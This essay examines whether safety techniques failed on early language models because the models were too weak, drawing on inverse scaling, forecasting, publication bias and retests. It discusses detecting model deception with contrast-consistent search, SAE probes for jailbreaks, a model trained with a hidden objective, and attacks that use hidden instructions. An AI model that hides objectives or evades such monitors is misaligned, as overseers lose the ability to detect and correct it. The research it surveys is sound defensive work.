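In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten worked examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The model then has to say whether it was right to take a bad bet that happened to win. Small models guessed. Models trained with about 10²² operations or more scored below chance, apparently because they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome.

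Anyone extending those curves would have forecast further decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling as the models grew on only four tasks. They fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

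So the simple forecast that larger models would do worse failed on seven of 11 tasks, less than one order of magnitude beyond the data. The contest's checks on private models couldn't have caught this, because those models came from different developers but covered much the same range of compute. The checks tested whether the trend held for other training recipes, not at larger scale. The organisers gave prizes for trends they had observed and didn't promise that the trends would continue, so it would be unfair to blame them.

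Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do the intended task. They call this speculative and didn't test it.

This is some of the better evidence for the claim that a model was too weak. Performance on these tasks had seemed to get worse as models grew, but on most of them it improved with still larger models. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that larger models would fix the failures would have been more right than wrong. McKenzie and colleagues add that GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown, the latter being one of the four tasks on which PaLM had still been getting worse with scale.

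A score that falls and then rises may still end up low, and on several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. The prompting method also mattered about as much as model size. When the researchers put a single worked example in the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks showed a steady decline with scale. When that example included a written chain of thought, PaLM models of every size scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens, a logical inference task on which scores had previously fallen and then risen as models grew, so fixing that task did not require a larger model.

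Trends can also reverse in the other direction. On a task about resisting instructions hidden in a text, some models in the contest improved with scale and then got worse. A technique that works on today's models could in principle stop working on larger ones.

More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reported inverse scaling in four open model families, including Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. On the affected problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These figures cover only problems that the researchers had classed as inverse, so part of the gap comes from how the problems were selected. Like the contest, the study identifies problems by their results, but a forecast would have to identify them in advance.

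### How predictable abilities are in general

The best-known successful forecast of an ability is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). OpenAI used models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and recorded the prediction before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction specified a measure, a scale and a training recipe, and it was close to the actual result.

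It was also a fairly favourable case. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly. GPT-4 still fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI published the prediction only together with the result, so outsiders can't verify that the prediction came first. In the same report, OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

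Forecasting a threshold is harder than this, because the small models may all do no better than guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way around this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning on a task moves the threshold to smaller models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. They measured how far it moves with different amounts of data, then estimated where it would be with almost none. In some cases they could predict success for models with up to four times as much compute. That is useful, but it is a smaller range than the eightfold increase from GPT-3 to PaLM.

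Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer tends to improve smoothly, but whether it gets the question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option 30% and the closest wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option a higher probability. To forecast accuracy, one must also forecast how probability spreads over the wrong options, which varies from question to question.

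*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lourie and others, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A forecaster who extended a smooth curve for a randomly chosen task would therefore often be wrong, even with several good data points.

#### What small models can tell us

*Small-Scale Experiments* is more optimistic about loss. The standard formula is

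L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, ε is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Many researchers had concluded that this formula breaks down for very small models. Lourie and colleagues found that it holds down to 4 million parameters if the researchers try enough training settings, such as learning rates. With 4 or 16 settings per size they couldn't estimate the curve reliably, with 64 it was rough, and with 256 it was accurate.

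At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings on each model has a 72% chance of finding none of the good ones for the smaller model and a 27% chance for the larger one. Equal effort on both can make the small model look worse than it is. These models are tiny by current standards, and the figures come from pretraining, so they may not apply to using a safety technique to fine-tune models with billions of parameters. But they are a reason to try more settings on small models than on large ones before concluding that the small ones are too weak.

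Even a well-tuned curve is risky to extend very far. The researchers fitted their formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, and it predicted results well for models about ten times larger. Further out, small sampling errors grew large enough to dominate the forecast. In one comparison of two network designs, the predicted winner at very large sizes depended on whether the researchers assumed that both designs had the same value of ε, which they couldn't determine from their experiments. Someone forecasting that technique A will overtake technique B at scale may be relying on a similar assumption without noticing.

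The link between loss and ability also holds only while the pretraining data stay the same. A forecast based on one data mix is little help in predicting another company's model, so even a forecast about scale needs to specify the training recipe.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid some of these problems by giving the model an expert's written solution instead of asking it to solve the task. At each token, they record the probability the model gave the expert's choice, how that choice ranked among the alternatives, and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't solve the problem may still give the crucial step a high probability.

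They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on difficult reasoning tests that they hadn't used to choose the combination. The predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. The measures also predicted a single model's accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

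This method could be adapted to safety techniques. Researchers could give small models expert critiques of harmful answers and measure the probability the models assign to the sentence that identifies the harm. If that probability rose steadily with model size while the models' own critiques stayed useless, researchers could base a forecast on it. The method would still need testing for this purpose, since ranking models on a maths exam is easier than locating the point where a technique starts to beat its baseline.

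Forecasting at a fixed scale is a different problem, and it sometimes works. On the four benchmarks where the estimates by Zhang and colleagues still fitted later models, the share of those models below the estimated upper limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. They checked only levels of compute that the earlier and later models both covered, so the result shows that recipes improved slowly on those benchmarks, but not that the estimates can be extended to larger models.

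All of this research predicts individual scores, but a claim about a safety technique concerns the difference between two scores, the technique's and its baseline's. If a forecaster can predict each score to within 3 points and the errors are independent, the predicted gain has an error of about 4 points. Many of the gains in the published cases are no larger than that.

### What a missing forecast shows

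A threshold can be real even if nobody predicted it. Most abilities are hard to forecast, and few safety researchers publish forecasts. A good series of models trained with the same recipe, or a failed retest on small models, can still support the claim that earlier models were too weak. Without a forecast, supporters of that claim can't cite a successful prediction as evidence, so they have to rely on experiments that separate the effect of scale from everything else.

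The lack of a prediction weakens the claim more when its supporter also lacks those experiments, because the claim then rests on a failure, a later success, and an explanation fitted to both afterward. It also weakens the claim if people had strong reasons to make a forecast and chose not to. A laboratory that asks for money or patience because a technique needs larger models has presumably thought about how much larger, and could publish its estimate.

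A correct forecast is also limited evidence. It shows that the forecaster understood something about what would happen, but that may have been how quickly prompts and fine-tuning improve.

### A forecast that could fail

In 2025, Lee and colleagues found no advantage for process supervision outside mathematics with base models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, so it would be a good subject for a real forecast. Someone who thinks those models were too weak could publish the following forecast now.

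- **Date of the forecast:** October 2026.
- **Technique:** a process-supervised reward model that chooses one of 16 solutions to each question.
- **Required ability:** telling whether a step in an argument about law, medicine or another non-mathematical subject is sound.
- **Scale:** the parameters of the reward model's base model, using the 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion versions of Qwen2.5.
- **Recipe:** the step and outcome labels from the 2025 study, the same solutions for every reward model, an equal search over training settings at each size, and three training runs per condition.
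- **Measure and baseline:** the share of 3,000 new questions answered correctly, minus the share for an outcome-supervised reward model of the same size.
- **Prediction:** a gain of at most 1 point at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and at least 3 points at 72 billion.
- **Probability:** 25%.
- **Deadline:** 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test by then, the forecast is void and earns no credit.

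If only one of the two reward models gets the answer right on 12% of the questions, the gain has a standard error of about 0.6 points, before counting variation between training runs, and the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either way. An interval entirely below 3 points at 72 billion parameters would count against the forecast. An interval entirely above 1 point at 7 or 14 billion would also count against it, because the small models would have been capable enough.

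If the rival explanation is right and bad labels caused the failure, the same experiment should give a different result. The gain should stay near zero at every model size with the old labels, and should appear at 7 billion parameters once people have corrected them. Running the experiment with both sets of labels would cost roughly twice as much and would test both explanations at once.

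## Counting the techniques that never worked

The claim that early models were too weak is best known from techniques that eventually worked, such as Constitutional AI and process supervision. People can make the same claim about techniques that never worked, so a fair test has to count those too.

Suppose researchers tried 40 safety techniques on early language models, all 40 failed, and supporters of each one said it needed more capable models. Years later, 6 of them work. The supporters have so far been right about at most 6 of the 40, or 15%, but anyone who looks only at those 6 will find that they were right every time. If half of the 6 work because of better prompts or training data, the supporters were right about only 3 of the 40, or 7.5%.

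These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have compiled the real ones for AI safety. They illustrate survivorship bias. Supporters of the other 34 techniques gave the same excuse, so the excuse is no evidence that a technique will succeed.

### Failures that may not be final

Some of the 34 may yet succeed, which makes 15% too low. Suppose 20 of the techniques failed before 2022 and 5 of those (25%) have since worked, while the other 20 failed in the past year and only 1 (5%) has worked. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the older group's rate is a better estimate of how many of the newer techniques will eventually work.

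Researchers also seldom retry an abandoned technique on a stronger model, which makes the count too low. Models may have passed a technique's real threshold years ago without anyone noticing. If researchers retried only 16 of the 40 techniques, the 6 successes are 38% of those retried. That is probably too high for the whole group, because people tend to retry the techniques that look most promising. The share that would work on current models is probably between 15% (6 of 40) and 38%.

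Medical researchers can reduce this kind of bias by listing clinical trials before they begin, for example when an ethics committee approves them, and later checking what became of each. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, reviewed 20 studies that did this. They excluded studies that listed trials after they had started, because the results could already have influenced which trials were listed. They found strong evidence that trials with positive or significant results were more likely to be published. Trials without significant results also took longer to appear.

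AI safety researchers could make a similar list of every technique that someone tried on a language model before the end of 2022, with disappointing results that they blamed on the model. They would have to choose the techniques without considering how well each has worked since. Then they could retest all of them, or a random sample, on the same current models, with equal effort on each. This would reveal thresholds that nobody had noticed, and repeating the tests every few years would catch techniques that succeed later. To find out whether scale made the difference, they would also have to run each successful new recipe on small or old models.

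The list should include each technique's original measure and baseline. When Dwan and colleagues compared clinical trials with their original plans, between 40% and 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. Similarly, a technique that failed by its original measure could later be counted as a success by a different one.

### Failures that nobody published

A list made from published papers will leave out many failures, which makes the excuse look better than it is. The clearest figures come from social science. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments that had all passed the same rigorous review before they began. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the missing results were therefore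 never written up, so journals had no chance to reject them. *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, reports that 20% of the null results and about 60% of the strong ones were published.

If those rates applied to the invented example, the 34 published failures would represent 170 failures in total, and the 6 successes would represent 10. The excuse would then have proved true for at most 10 of 180 techniques, or about 6%. Survey experiments are very different from AI safety research, so this only shows how much unpublished failures could change the estimate.

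*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Part of the gap might come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas, but publication bias is a plausible cause of much of it.

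Machine learning seems to have the same problem. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers on using neural networks to solve fluid equations faster than standard methods. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of those used a weak baseline, such as a standard solver set to a needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven.

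McGreivy and Hakim also checked how researchers report unfavorable results. Researchers generally accept that one popular type of neural network is slower than standard solvers on these equations. In a random sample of 60 papers that used it, only 7 compared its speed with a standard solver's anywhere in the text. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. They call this evidence of biased reporting rather than proof.

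*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Companies that test safety methods on their own models have no general duty to report the ones they drop. Safety research may be more open than the rest of AI research, since some of its best-known papers report failures, including the two debate studies from 2022.

Publishing more failures would help only if the reports explained them well enough. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) proposes separating failures of method from sound experiments that found no effect, with another category for cases where nobody can tell which happened. Many failures that people blame on weak models would belong in that category until someone retested them.

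### Retesting a whole list

Nobody appears to have retested a full list of safety techniques, but researchers have retested many changes to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), by Narang and colleagues, tested more than 40 published changes under one training recipe and found that most gave no improvement. The models had about 220 million parameters, so supporters of the failed changes could have argued that the changes needed larger models.

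Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 changes (their count of 20 configurations includes the unmodified baseline). Only two clearly improved results on a set of 12 benchmarks after a correction for the number of tests. One of those two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

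The evidence for the remaining success, a change called Softpick, is weaker than it looks. In a comparison of three runs with Softpick and three without, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. With 19 changes tested, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 10%. On the other hand, the researchers used the same training settings for every change, so some of the failures might have worked with settings that suited them. They also chose the list by hand. The 2026 study tested a new set of changes, so it doesn't show how the 2021 failures would do on larger models.

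A simple count of successes and failures would also miss how a technique's advantage varies with conditions. Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, are one example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that much of their claimed advantage over AdamW, the usual choice, came from poor tuning of AdamW. The best alternatives' advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. But *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a later large-scale study in which two of the alternatives, Muon and SOAP, again beat AdamW when trained with very large batches of data. A list of techniques should therefore also record how large each gain is and under what conditions it appears.

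The Inverse Scaling Prize gives more support to people who blame weak models. The organisers had chosen the 11 tasks before Wei and colleagues tested them on PaLM, and the trend reversed on seven. The study's first version used modified prompts, but a later version used the original ones, so the final result doesn't depend on new wording. Seven in 11 is far above 15%, but these were test tasks rather than safety techniques, and a reversed trend is a much lower standard than a technique that works.

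### Contrast-consistent search

A count also needs a category for techniques whose value researchers still dispute. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed one such technique, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is meant to identify what a model believes from its internal activity, without labelled examples. A reliable version could show when a model says something it believes to be false.

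The method starts with a question and two opposite answers. In an example from *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), the question is "Are cats mammals?" The model reads one version of the text that answers yes and one that answers no, and researchers record its activations, the numbers that it computes internally. A small classifier called a probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "yes" and p⁻ the probability for "no", the researchers train the probe to minimise

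(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

But the formula rewards consistency, and many things besides truth are consistent. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, the best possible score, although the probe has learned nothing about truth. The same is possible with any property that a question either has or lacks, as long as the probe can read it from the activations.

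*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) made this objection and tested it by adding distractions to texts. Probes could end up detecting which of two irrelevant words had been added to a text, or a character's opinion when the text included one.

Supporters have two replies. Burns had already argued that a capable model should contain only a few features that behave like truth, such as its own beliefs and its picture of what people believe, so researchers could check each one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and adjusts each group so that a distraction no longer stands out. This helps with planted distractions, but it doesn't separate what a model believes from what it thinks some character would say.

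A larger model wouldn't change the formula. Someone who blames weak models would have to claim that truth becomes the most prominent feature as models grow. Researchers could test this by using the same planted distractions on models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and checking whether the probes still pick up the distractions at every size. Either result is possible, since larger models may also represent other people's opinions more clearly.

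In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a different method from CCS, in which a model finds a set of labels that fit together and then trains on them, did as well as training on correct labels in three tasks. It didn't work for concepts that weren't already prominent in the model, which is close to the original objection to CCS. The result supports the broader aim of learning without human labels, but it shouldn't count as a late success for CCS.

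### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each latent would match a concept people could understand, so they could search a model for signs of deception or harmful intent.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on new data and on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some probes used a few SAE latents, while the baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do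 better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on a single latent did much worse. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on activations rebuilt from the latents also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar data than one on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was missing from the SAEs altogether.

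This failure can't be due to a weak model, since the linear probe found the harmful intent almost perfectly in the same activations. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or that the SAEs may have missed or blurred the concepts that matter.

An independent study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, got similar results when it tested SAE probes on many datasets. The probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In an accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash and Josh report that their results became "substantially more negative" than in their earlier work. They wanted SAEs to win, but they repeatedly found promising gains that disappeared when they tried hard to find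 a strong baseline.

The case for SAEs is still open, partly because the DeepMind test left them little room to show an advantage. No method can score much above 0.999. The researchers had also used SAEs to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless data, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts, and removing these differences helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni's team found similar problems using simpler tools. Smith and colleagues also describe an Anthropic study on misuse of biology in which SAE probes had a slight advantage.

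Supporters can also say that detecting a known concept is the wrong test, because SAEs are most useful when people don't know what to look for. Anthropic reported in 2025 that teams of researchers had used SAEs, along with other tools, to find a hidden objective it had trained into a model. That use suits SAEs better, but it's harder to tell how much they contributed.

DeepMind's team reduced its work on SAEs but didn't abandon them. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if researchers made significant progress on the core problems, and named a newer design, Matryoshka SAEs, as an encouraging sign. Work on repairs has continued, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with a modified version on four text-classification tasks, using five training runs of each.

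### Scale as a defence against attacks

Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps behaving properly when someone looks for inputs that make it fail. One hopeful view is that models are easy to trick because they are weak, so more capable ones will resist attacks without special defences. Image recognition gives this some support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites studies in which larger networks and more training data improved robustness, and others that concluded scale alone wasn't a full solution.

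For language models, the same study found that larger models without defences were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably, and remained easy to attack. Training a model on attacks, called adversarial training, used compute much more efficiently than making the model larger. Scale still helped, because larger models with this training adapted better to attacks that weren't in the training.

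More recent evidence also doesn't show a steady benefit from size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, apparently without adversarial training. Attacks that inserted sentences into the text succeeded more often as the models got larger, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results count against the idea that robustness automatically increases with size in this range.

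Ordinary changes to a text give different results from attacks. *FLUKE* (2025) made small edits to maths problems and measured how badly they affected Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For spelling changes, the error measure was 10% for the smallest model and 2% for the two larger ones. For changes that involved negation, it was 22%, 17% and 18%, in order of model size. Someone who tested only spelling might have concluded that the smallest model was too weak and that scale had solved the problem.

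Some weaknesses may even get worse. McKenzie and colleagues expected still larger models to keep getting worse at resisting instructions hidden in a text.

Another reason for caution is that the attacker's effort matters as much as the size of the model. Many attacks succeed more often with more compute, so a larger model can look robust just because the researchers didn't attack it hard enough. A fair test has to vary the compute for the attack, the defence and the model separately.

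Scale may still help. The evidence that larger models resist attacks better is stronger when developers also train them to do so. Nobody has shown a size above which undefended language models reliably resist attacks.

### From the count to a verdict

The count gives a starting probability that the models were too weak, before considering evidence about a particular technique. In the invented example, the excuse has proved correct for at most 15% of techniques so far. Some real thresholds probably haven't been found yet, so suppose the probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

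As in the calculation for forecasts, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio, called a likelihood ratio, which here compares models that were too weak with models that weren't. A late success with a new recipe has a low ratio, perhaps 1.5, because better prompts and training could have caused it. This gives

(1/4) × 1.5 = 0.375

which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. The claim has become a little more likely, but it is still probably false.

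A technique that now works on a stronger model may still have failed earlier for some other reason. Suppose 400 techniques failed, 80 because the models were too weak and 320 for other reasons. Researchers retry few failed techniques, so suppose 21% of the first group and 14% of the second later succeed. That gives about 17 successes in the first group and 45 in the second. Weak models therefore caused the original failure of only 17 of the 62 techniques that later succeeded, or about 27%.

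Now suppose researchers have much better evidence. In a same-recipe series, the technique beats its baseline only on the larger models, and this has a likelihood ratio of 6. A serious retest with the new recipe fails on small models, with a ratio of 3, and someone published a correct dated forecast of the threshold, with a ratio of 2. Then

(1/4) × 6 × 3 × 2 = 9

which is a probability of 90%. All of these ratios are illustrative, and so is the starting probability. The table shows how much the answer depends on where one starts.

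| Starting probability | After a late success with a new recipe | After the series, the failed retest and the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 65% |
| 20% | 27% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 97% |

The count of failures matters most when the other evidence is weak. Someone who knows only about the successes might start with a probability of 50% or higher and conclude from a late success alone that the earlier models were probably too weak.

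Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. The calculation that reaches 90% leaves out the ratio of 1.5 for the late success, because the same-recipe series already shows that the technique works on large models. Including it would count the same success twice and raise the answer to 93%.

The failed retest may also overlap with the series. If the series already used the new recipe on similar small models, another failure on them is unsurprising, and its ratio might be 1.2 instead of 3. The probability then falls from 90% to 78%. If the forecaster had also seen the results of the series before publishing, the forecast adds no evidence, and the probability falls to 64%.
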